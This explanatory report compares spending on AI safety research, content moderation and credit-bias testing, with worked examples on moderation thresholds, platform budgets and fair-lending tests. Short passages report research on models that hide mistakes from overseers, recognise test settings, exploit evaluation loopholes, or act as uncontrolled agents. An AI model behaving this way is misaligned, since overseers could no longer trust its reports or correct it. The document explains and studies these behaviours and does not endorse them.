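# How much AI spending goes to safety research, and how much to bias and content-moderation work

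## What counts as spending on safety, on bias and on content moderation?

Spending on AI safety is the money, staff time and computing power that companies, governments and charitable foundations put into preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People use the phrase for activities as different as blocking insults in a chatbot, checking that an algorithm treats loan applicants fairly, and researching whether a highly capable system would stay under its operators' control. Estimates of how much goes to each vary widely, partly because the people making them define the categories differently.

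### Three examples

Content moderation means finding and acting on material that breaks a platform's or a product's rules. Toxicity filtering is narrower: the automatic detection and removal of abusive, hateful or sexual text from training data, prompts or model output. For example, a company that runs a chatbot or a social network might filter hateful text with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which scores each message and blocks the ones that score too high. Without the filter, hateful messages immediately harm the people they attack and those who have to read them. The company pays for the filter as a running cost of its product. It checks the filter by comparing its decisions with human judgements on a sample, counting both the hateful messages it missed and the harmless ones it blocked. Wrongful blocks can also do damage. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026),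 a survey of 69,290 conference papers, cites research in which filters of this kind harmed speakers of African American English.

A bank that uses a model to score loan applications has a different problem. The model may turn down applicants from one group more often than equally reliable applicants from another. The harm to those applicants is immediate, though a refused mortgage can affect a family's finances for decades. The bank pays to test the model for such differences, largely to comply with the law, and an analyst compares approval rates and errors between groups. These are easy to calculate, but people disagree over which gaps are unfair. Academic work on such questions is part of AI ethics research, which studies the harms AI causes to people and groups, including discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

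A researcher who wants to know whether a model deceives its overseers might build a staged task, such as a simulated office job in which the model would score better by hiding a mistake, and record what the model reports. The experiment harms nobody, but the same behaviour in a model with access to real systems could harm the operator's customers or, in the worst case, a very large number of people. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind), a government institute or a foundation pays for the research.

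Checking success is much harder for the deception test than for the filter or the loan model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI by over 100 independent experts, found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. An honest answer in the test may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test. The report rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but describes the tools that look inside a model for signs of deception as still unreliable.

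Safety research means alignment research together with research on preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Alignment research, which includes deception tests, is work on making AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Near-term harm work means work on harms that deployed systems already cause, chiefly toxic output, harmful posts and biased decisions. The two categories use overlapping techniques. A classifier that catches slurs is similar to one that catches requests for help with a pathogen, and a lab can run both as safeguards, which are classifiers and monitors that work alongside a deployed model to catch misuse or dangerous behaviour. If a budget has a single line for "filters", readers cannot tell from it which harm the money was meant to prevent.

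### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Seth Baum (2016), a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described two groups of experts. One wanted action now against superintelligent computers that might be decades or centuries away. The other found such fears speculative and preferred to work on existing and near-future AI. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two factions "futurist" and "presentist". Near-term AI, according to the institute's summary of that paper, is AI that already exists or could be built within a few years. Long-term AI is mainly AI that could equal or exceed human cognition.

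Baum thought the quarrel was a poor focus of attention. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) also argued that people were wrong to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. But their own description shows that the labels were imprecise. They characterised short-term challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, by their timing, as immediate or imminent, but longer-term concerns by confidence, as less certain.

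Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, took the labels apart and found four dimensions in them:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: do the effects on society arrive soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well does anyone understand the problem?
- Extremity: should researchers consider harms of every size, or give priority to the largest?

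Each of these is a spectrum, and a problem can be near-term on some and long-term on others. Biased lending, for example, involves current systems and well-understood effects. But Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make their impact long-term by any reasonable standard.

Deceptive and disobedient AI has moved in the opposite direction. In 2020 it was fair to place it at the far end of all four scales. By 2026 the systems existed and researchers could observe some of the behaviour directly, including models that exploit loopholes in their evaluations. Outside the laboratory, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes mounting reports of out-of-control AI agents, meaning systems that act on a computer with little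 supervision. This work still differs from moderation and bias work in how extreme the harm could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, describes loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause this, so the catastrophe was still a forecast. "Near-term harm work" remains a usable name for moderation and bias work as long as nobody takes it to mean that all other harms are far off.

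### What official documents include

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) had a section on bias. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, the report grouped risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions covered reliability, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of general-purpose AI, covered labour markets, a global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

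The 2026 edition keeps the three groups but changes what is in them. Malicious use now covers AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery, along with manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions group covers only reliability and loss of control, and the systemic risks group only labour markets and human autonomy. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections. The stated reason is that the 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and is meant to complement other work on broader social impacts. A government that switched from the 2025 headings to the 2026 ones when sorting its grants could therefore show a drop in "safety" spending without cancelling any projects. Both editions also use "safety" more broadly than the definition of safety research above, since they include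 job losses, which alignment research does not deal with.

Frontier labs define safety more narrowly. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. In the list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, ten of the twelve cover some mix of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control (including AI that automates AI research or operates autonomously). Google and the Emirati company G42 add manipulation. Only two mention discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the Canadian developer Cohere covers illegal discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

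Silva and Oduro object that, under most of these frameworks, no finding of racial disparity would trigger a safeguard, however large the disparity or consequential the decision. That is a fair reading of the documents, but it is weaker evidence about budgets. A framework governs which risks can delay or stop a release, and a company may pay for bias testing under another policy. Microsoft's framework, for instance, lets the company release low-risk and medium-risk models in line with the requirements of a separate Responsible AI Program.

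*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda from July 2026, avoids the argument by grouping research mainly by activity, starting with assessing risks and then building trustworthy systems. Loss of control and downstream impacts have adjacent headings under risk assessment. This grouping is more useful for planning a research project than for auditing a budget, because a test for bias and a test for deception could both go under "system evaluations".

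### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The British institute's original remit included chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control of a superintelligent computer. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that it also focused partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and quotes Kyle as promising that its work "won't change".

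Both statements can be true only if the institute was doing little on bias by then. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, suggested something similar when he said the focus had been on security from the start. Outside experts took the announcement more seriously. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told LBC he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the parliamentary science committee in a letter that his own department would handle bias work. It would do so through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which concerns the responsible adoption of AI across the economy. Neither the press release nor the letter gave any spending figures, so they document the change of remit but not its effect on bias spending.

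The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on present harms such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which content moderators also deal with every day. It also kept its work on alignment. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves". The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant fund under the new name, which offered up to £200,000 per grant for work that included the oversight and control of highly capable systems.

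The American change was sharper in tone. On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement does not mention bias. It also does not mention loss of control, so the American remit is narrower on paper than the British one.

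Some bias work continued elsewhere in the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 organisations, and gave it six task groups, including one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* adds that the consortium had published no records of its meetings or accomplishments, so it is unclear how much work the task groups do.

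By autumn 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Counting the full $10 million as safety research would overstate safety spending. The centre's duties under the 2025 statement also include assessing foreign AI systems, their adoption and the state of international competition, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a unit that evaluates models for both safety and capabilities. No published breakdown shows what share goes to safety.

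### Shares and units

The share of AI research that goes to safety depends on what counts as safety and on the total it is divided by. Silva and Oduro surveyed ten conferences that accepted 20,160 papers in 2025, and they class 1,282 of those papers as safety and 1,213 as ethics. Safety therefore makes up 6.4% of all the papers (1,282 ÷ 20,160) but 51% of the two fields combined (1,282 ÷ 2,495). People can use the same survey to argue that AI research neglects safety or that safety has crowded out ethics.

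The numerator is no more certain. Silva and Oduro call their definitions a design choice, and they could easily have classified some topics differently. They count social bias in a language model as ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. They count methods for protecting privacy during training as ethics, but attacks that extract private data from a language model as safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from an overlapping set of conferences by keyword and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. Safety's share is 44.6% if none of the mixed papers count as safety and 54.1% if they all do, which moves it from slightly behind the share purely on ethics to clearly ahead.

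The safety share also depends on whether one counts money, staff, papers or compute, which is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, usually measured in chip-hours. A hypothetical lab might have 1,000 researchers, with 100 of them in a safety group that uses 2% of the chip-hours. Its safety share would be 10% by staff and 2% by compute. If chips take up three quarters of the research budget and salaries the rest, and all researchers are paid equally, the share by money would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

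Papers are the easiest of the four to count because anyone can read them, but they are a poor measure of commercial work. A bank that tests its loan model has no reason to publish the result, and neither does a company that retunes its hate-speech filter. Staff counts miss moderators who work for outside contractors. Spending figures would include the bank's test, the filter work and the contractors if companies published them in enough detail.

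## How do toxicity filtering and content moderation work, and what do they cost?

Social networks run the largest moderation operations, with tens of thousands of people and budgets in the billions of dollars. Chatbot companies use many of the same methods on a smaller scale. A social network's moderation costs depend heavily on how many posts software can handle without human review.

### From written rules to appeals

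The EU's Digital Services Act makes large online platforms report on their moderation, so the process at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is fairly well documented. It starts with Meta's Community Standards, written rules that apply worldwide and cover nudity, bullying, fraud and much else. When reviewers find a post that breaks a rule, they record which one. Software trains classifiers on these labelled examples, adjusting them until their scores match the reviewers' decisions as closely as possible. The classifiers can then estimate how likely a new post is to break a given rule.

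According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company first runs a new classifier in a mode that only logs the actions it would have taken, and reviewers check the results on current posts. The company also needs to set the scores at which it acts. A simple system has two thresholds. It automatically removes posts that score above the higher one, sends posts between the two to a reviewer, and leaves the rest up. Software moves posts up the review queue if they look severe, are spreading fast or probably break a rule.

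Two of Meta's three main tools are simpler than a classifier. Rate limits stop bots by capping how fast an account can post, and matching software finds copies of material that Meta has already judged to break its rules.

Software can enforce some rules with less human help than others. From January to June 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of unpaid content from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement. People still made most of the decisions about threats, probably in part because a threat and a joke can use the same words.

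In the same six months, users appealed 2.25 million removals and Meta restored 786,000 items, or about 35%. The rate was 55% for nudity and 12% for hateful conduct. These rates are approximate because some restorations followed appeals from earlier periods. Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and won 30% of the time, according to European Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026. People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so the error rate for all removals should be lower than the rate for appealed ones.

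Meta also publishes the share of automated removals that it later reversed. For ordinary content on Facebook, this ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta had one reviewer for Maltese and 343 for Italian, where the rate was 23.1%, so a shortage of reviewers cannot fully explain the high rates. These figures may omit mistakes that nobody challenged.

### Where to set the threshold

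Suppose a platform receives a billion posts a day and 0.1% of them, or one million, break its rules. A classifier catches 95% of the violations, or 950,000 posts, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999 million harmless posts, or 999,000. Only 49% of the 1,949,000 flagged posts are true violations, because there are so many more harmless posts than violations.

If human reviewers spend 30 seconds on every flagged post, the work takes about 16,200 hours a day. That requires roughly 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting time for breaks, training or second opinions. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one. The error rates and the $15 hourly wage are invented for illustration.

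| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Posts to review per day | True violations among them | Review hours per day | Wages per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.02% | 999,800 | 80% | 8,332 | $46 million |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 1,949,000 | 49% | 16,242 | $89 million |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 5,985,000 | 17% | 49,875 | $273 million |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches another 150,000 violations a day and takes about three minutes of review time for each extra violation caught. Lowering it again, from middle to low, catches only 40,000 more, at about 50 minutes each. Removing flagged posts automatically would avoid nearly all of the review cost, but at the middle threshold it would delete 999,000 harmless posts a day.

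The example is close to real conditions. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Meta calculates prevalence from views, not posts. Gatchalian (2025) reported in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* that TikTok was flagging 1.6 million videos a day in early 2025. Its software removed 85% of them before a person saw them. Reviewing the remaining 240,000 by hand would take 2,000 hours a day at 30 seconds each.

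Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the EU in late 2025. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. A high threshold for flagging posts would produce numbers like these. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected such figures from eight platforms and advise caution in comparing them. For instance, YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, and the two numbers probably don't measure the same thing.

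Companies can also choose a denominator that makes their error rate look low. Meta wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. That rate allows up to 100 million mistakes for every hundred billion items. Meta's enforcement precision on Facebook, the share of its actions that were correct, was about 91% in mid-2026, so roughly one action in eleven was wrong.

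In January 2025, Meta made a change like the one in the table, aiming to remove fewer harmless posts. By August it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had fallen by 20%. Meta also loosened some of its rules in January, so the threshold change does not account for all of these results.

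### The same steps in a chatbot

Before training a language model, a chatbot company can run a toxicity classifier over the huge collection of text the model will learn from, much of it from the web, and remove whatever scores too high. The company does this once per collection. If the filter is too strict, the model learns less about subjects that come up in abusive text, including abuse itself.

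The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. People or other models write or rate answers to such requests, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. The usual mistake is refusing a harmless question, such as one from a nurse about overdoses. Finally, classifiers can check each prompt before the model answers and each answer before the user sees it. Like a social network's classifiers, they use thresholds to decide what to block, and they add a little compute to every conversation. When a classifier wrongly blocks a question, the user will usually rephrase it rather than appeal, so the company gets fewer appeals to learn from.

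The labels used to train an early toxicity classifier were cheap. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had signed three contracts with the outsourcing company Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama's workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to train OpenAI's classifier to detect such text. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress, and Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. HuffPost Greece reported similar complaints from former moderators for Meta's contractors in Kenya, with pay as low as $1.50 an hour.

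At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of labelling, about as many hours as the imaginary platform above needs for one day of review. OpenAI could reuse the labels for every later message, while a platform that relies on human review has to pay reviewers again each day.

### Filters and dialect

Models can also learn the wrong thing from labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined methods for making language models produce less toxic text. It compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, before and after detoxification. Perplexity rose much more on text that had features of African American English, or that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on text in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. The detoxified models were also worse at continuing a passage that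 began in African American English.

The paper traces the problem to correlations in the data. Words for minority groups often appear in attacks on those groups, and datasets label some dialect features as toxic more often than they should. A classifier can score well on such data by treating the dialect or the word as a sign of toxicity, and a model that learns to avoid toxicity then avoids the dialect and the words too.

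The models were small by the standards of 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots. The mechanism could still affect any system that learns from skewed labels, and an average error rate can hide it. The classifier in the example above wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, which could be an average of 0.48% for speakers of a dialect who write 5% of the posts and 0.08% for everyone else. Those speakers would lose harmless posts at six times the rate of other users, and a lower threshold could make this worse. Moderation spending can therefore create a need for bias spending, because the company has to pay for separate tests by dialect to find the problem and probably for new labels from people who speak the dialect to fix it.

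### What platforms say they spend

Meta has given three totals for its spending on "safety and security" since 2016, and they are hard to reconcile. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) put it at more than $13 billion by September 2021, or around $2.5 billion a year. Meta's *Preventing Election Interference*, an undated company page, puts it at more than $20 billion. But in October 2024 Meta's head of public policy for Canada told Canadian parliamentarians that it was more than $50 billion (openparliament.ca, 2024).

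If the 2021 and 2024 figures cover the same activities, Meta spent about $37 billion in three years, an annual rate nearly five times its earlier one. Spending may have risen sharply, or the company may have begun counting more activities. It has not published a breakdown that would show which. "Safety and security" also covers more than moderation, including work against foreign influence operations and the protection of politicians' accounts.

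TikTok's figure is more consistent but no more detailed. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Head of Trust and Safety Briefing* reported in July 2025 that the company was spending more than $2 billion a year to protect teenagers and support creators. In December, the same newspaper's *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety* (2025) reported that the head of TikTok Korea put trust and safety spending at $2 billion a year. TikTok was then known to have 40,000 people in this work. That comes to $50,000 per person, which would have to cover software as well as pay. This is plausible only if many of them work in low-wage countries or for cheap contractors.

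### Moderator numbers and cuts

Meta put its safety and security workforce at 40,000 in 2021 and again in August 2025. TikTok no longer gives a total. Its *Terms of Service Report* for late 2023, filed in California, mentioned more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals, but its filing for late 2025 mentioned only "thousands".

The EU reports give more specific figures. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. The company had, however, added 64 since its previous report. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its March and August 2026 reports, Social Media Today also reported.

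Platforms' counts of human reviewers are easy to misread. Meta's report for early 2025 lists reviewers by language, for a total of 7,932. About two thirds of them work in Spanish or Portuguese, in teams that also cover content from outside the EU. The list leaves out about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle material, such as nudity, that needs no language skills. A reviewer who speaks two languages may also be counted twice. Google warned against adding up its own figures for this reason, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). Trujillo and colleagues found that X had reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

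In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside vendors and more on AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied its moderators. According to a *Financial Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models already handle about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta plans to raise that to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Its sources said the aim was largely to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denies this, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

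TikTok announced 300 job cuts in Dublin in July 2026, mostly in trust and safety, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). More than 400 trust and safety employees had left TikTok's London offices the year before, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*.

Accounts differ on whether the quality of moderation has suffered. In Meta's tests, its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), Meta employees described "skeleton teams" and tools that miss nuance, especially outside English. Both could be right, because average results across all content may improve while results in smaller languages get worse. TikTok moderators told the press about a weapons detector that mistook hand gestures for guns and a blood detector that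 reacted to stains on walls.

### How much of this is AI spending?

Most of the money in these totals pays to protect users from other people. Social networks would have to deal with threats, scams and stolen photographs even if nobody had ever built a language model. When a contractor in Lisbon reviews a threat that a person wrote, AI's only role may have been to put the post in the queue. If Meta then replaces the contractor with a language model, its spending on AI goes up and its spending on moderation probably goes down, but it is still paying to prevent the same harm.

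Some content moderation deals with harm that AI helps to cause. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. In all of 2025, it removed over 159 million scam advertisements. Removal counts are a crude guide to cost, since difficult cases can take far longer than easy ones, but they suggest that AI-made harm was still a small part of moderation work.

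Public records cannot give a better estimate. The EU keeps a database in which platforms explain their individual moderation decisions, with a category for "synthetic media". In the second half of 2025, TikTok never used that category, and X applied it to almost every decision it recorded.

Chatbot filters belong more clearly under AI spending, whether or not a lab's safeguards also count as safety research, but frontier labs do not publish what they spend on toxicity filtering. The Sama contracts are a rare case with a known price. They were worth $200,000, one ten-thousandth of what TikTok says it spends on trust and safety in a year. The $200,000 excludes OpenAI's own staff and compute, which may well have cost more than the labels.

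## How is bias in credit decisions tested and corrected, and who pays?

American lenders have faced laws against credit discrimination for about 50 years and have used scoring formulas for most of that time, so their bias tests are much older than chatbot filters. Little was known about how the tests work in practice until Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. They did not interview anyone at small lenders, and they finished the interviews before the federal rule change of April 2026.

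### Testing a model

A lender usually starts by sorting its models by risk, and those that approve or price loans get the closest attention. Analysts then remove race, sex and obvious proxies for them from the model's inputs. Some lenders keep lists of green, yellow and red variables. Finally, the analysts compare the model's results between groups, which requires knowing who belongs to which group.

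Outside the mortgage market, lenders generally have no record of an applicant's race, so they estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the applicant's surname with their address. Suppose 30% of Americans with a certain surname are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as anyone else to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then (0.3 × 3) ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), or 56%. An analyst can give that application a weight of 0.56 in the figures for Black applicants.

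Such estimates of race are wrong for many individuals and can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Black and colleagues found that lenders have little incentive to ask borrowers about race, because regulators accept the estimates. Lenders have no similar method for disability or most other protected characteristics, and testing tends to cover only race and sex.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. A common rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule from 1978 US hiring guidelines, compares this ratio with 0.80. Lending law has no such threshold, and several interviewees wished regulators would set one.

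Analysts also check whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points. With only 50 in each group, the same approval rates would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

The approval ratio doesn't account for who would have repaid. Suppose 900 applicants in group A and 850 in group B would repay a loan. If the lender approves 570 of these reliable applicants in group A and 395 in group B, it rejects 37% of them in group A and 54% in group B. Real lenders can't calculate these error rates directly, because they never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. One lender in the interviews compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. A model could pass that test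 even if the lender had partly caused the gap, for example by charging one group higher interest.

Approval rates and error rates usually cannot both be equal across groups. Suppose 90% of group A and 85% of group B would repay, and a model approves 60% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group. It approves 56% of group A (0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 20%) but 54% of group B (0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20%). The approval rates would match only if both groups repaid equally often, or if the model approved future defaulters as often as everyone else, which would make it useless.

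In this example the conflict is small. If error rates were equal, a five-point difference in repayment could produce at most a five-point gap in approvals, so most of the 18-point gap must come from unequal error rates. For instance, reliable people in group B may have shorter credit histories, which lead the model to overestimate their risk.

### Looking for a fairer model

A lender that finds a large gap is supposed to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees used "drop-one" analysis: they removed each input in turn, retrained the model and checked the gap. Several said the method no longer works for complex models. A few firms instead train thousands of models with different settings and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which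 uses mortgage lending as its test case, suggests comparing different types of model first because this takes less work.

The table compares the lender's current model with an invented alternative that approves the same total number of people. It assumes the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $8,000 on each default.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A (of 1,000) | 600 | 560 |
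| Approved in group B (of 1,000) | 420 | 460 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Reliable applicants approved, group A | 63% | 59% |
| Reliable applicants approved, group B | 46% | 50% |
| Defaults among approved loans | 55 | 60 |
| Correct decisions (of 2,000) | 1,160 (58.0%) | 1,150 (57.5%) |
| Profit | $525,000 | $480,000 |

The alternative model passes the four-fifths rule and loses half a percentage point of accuracy, less than the one or two points that *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports lenders often accept. But profit falls by 9%, because one default cancels out the earnings from eight good loans. A lender that measures the loss in dollars might therefore reject a model that a lender measuring accuracy would accept, and Black and colleagues found lenders using each measure. The trade-off can also be milder, since models with almost the same accuracy can have quite different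 gaps between groups, which is the reason for searching through so many of them.

Executives on the business side decide whether a loss of model performance is acceptable, and the fair-lending team can only advise them. Some lenders allowed no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers object to a change of 0.000001 in a performance score. Another thought this was inconsistent, because a lender may let an ageing model get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining it. US law is unclear on how much a lender must give up. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), courts have found that a less discriminatory alternative may involve some administrative costs.

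Many lenders also make the work more expensive by keeping race data from the people who build their models, because they worry that using it in development would itself count as discrimination. A separate team runs the tests. At one firm, that team could tell the builders to change a model but could not show them the results, so the builders had to guess at a fix and send the model back.

### What the law requires in late 2026

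US law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that hurts one group more than another without a good business reason. Most of the testing described above checks for disparate impact. For decades, regulators applied both ideas under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all consumer credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages.

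In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the 1974 act, decided that the act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the rules had not included this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, and that includes choosing a neutral-looking criterion to stand in for race, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

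The rule took effect on 21 July and was still in force in early November, when Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) described a lawsuit that the National Urban League and another group had filed against it in Massachusetts. ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026) covers an earlier suit in Washington. Two of the plaintiffs in that suit, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis and bias-testing software to lenders, so they could lose business if their customers no longer have to test. The challengers have a reasonable case, since courts have consistently read the act as covering disparate impact.

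Lenders may cut back on testing even if the rule is eventually overturned. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that they worried more about regular visits from government examiners than about lawsuits, and one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Before it changed the rule, the CFPB had said it would stop pursuing bias cases based only on statistics. Voluntary testing can also be risky for a lender, because a plaintiff might use the results in court. Lenders have not published spending figures that would show whether they have cut back.

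Lenders still have some legal duties, because the CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act and states have their own discrimination laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company accused of failing to test its AI models for disparate impact. That December, New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules, which apply to lending. A national lender therefore still has reasons to test its models, although state attorneys general do not usually send examiners to check them every year.

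The European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their providers will have to look for bias and correct it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). Until then, European lenders mostly answer to existing banking, consumer-credit and discrimination law.

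The same amendment made it easier to test for bias with real data. Under the original act, providers of high-risk systems could process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. A European bank could in principle test with its customers' actual ethnic origin, if it could persuade them to provide it, whereas an American bank would estimate it from their surnames and addresses.

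### Where the money sits

Lenders pay for nearly all of this work. The fair-lending team is usually part of the compliance department. A separate model risk management team checks that the lender's models are reliable, and the two teams often argue over how much model performance to give up to reduce bias. Lenders also buy software and advice from firms such as SolasAI. Lenders don't publish these costs separately, so outsiders can't total them.

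The largest cost might be lost profit that doesn't appear in any budget. In the example, the fairer model earned $45,000 less on 2,000 applications, or $22.50 per application. At that rate, a lender with a million applications a year would give up $22.5 million in profit, while ten analysts for testing, at $200,000 each, would cost it $2 million. The figures are invented, but they show why a lender might willingly pay for testing and then refuse to use the fairer model.

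Surveys of AI spending are likely to miss most of the money spent on testing and correcting bias in credit decisions. Many credit models are ordinary statistical formulas that banks used long before they had AI budgets. An executive asked about "AI ethics" may not think of the compliance staff who test these models.

### What company surveys measure

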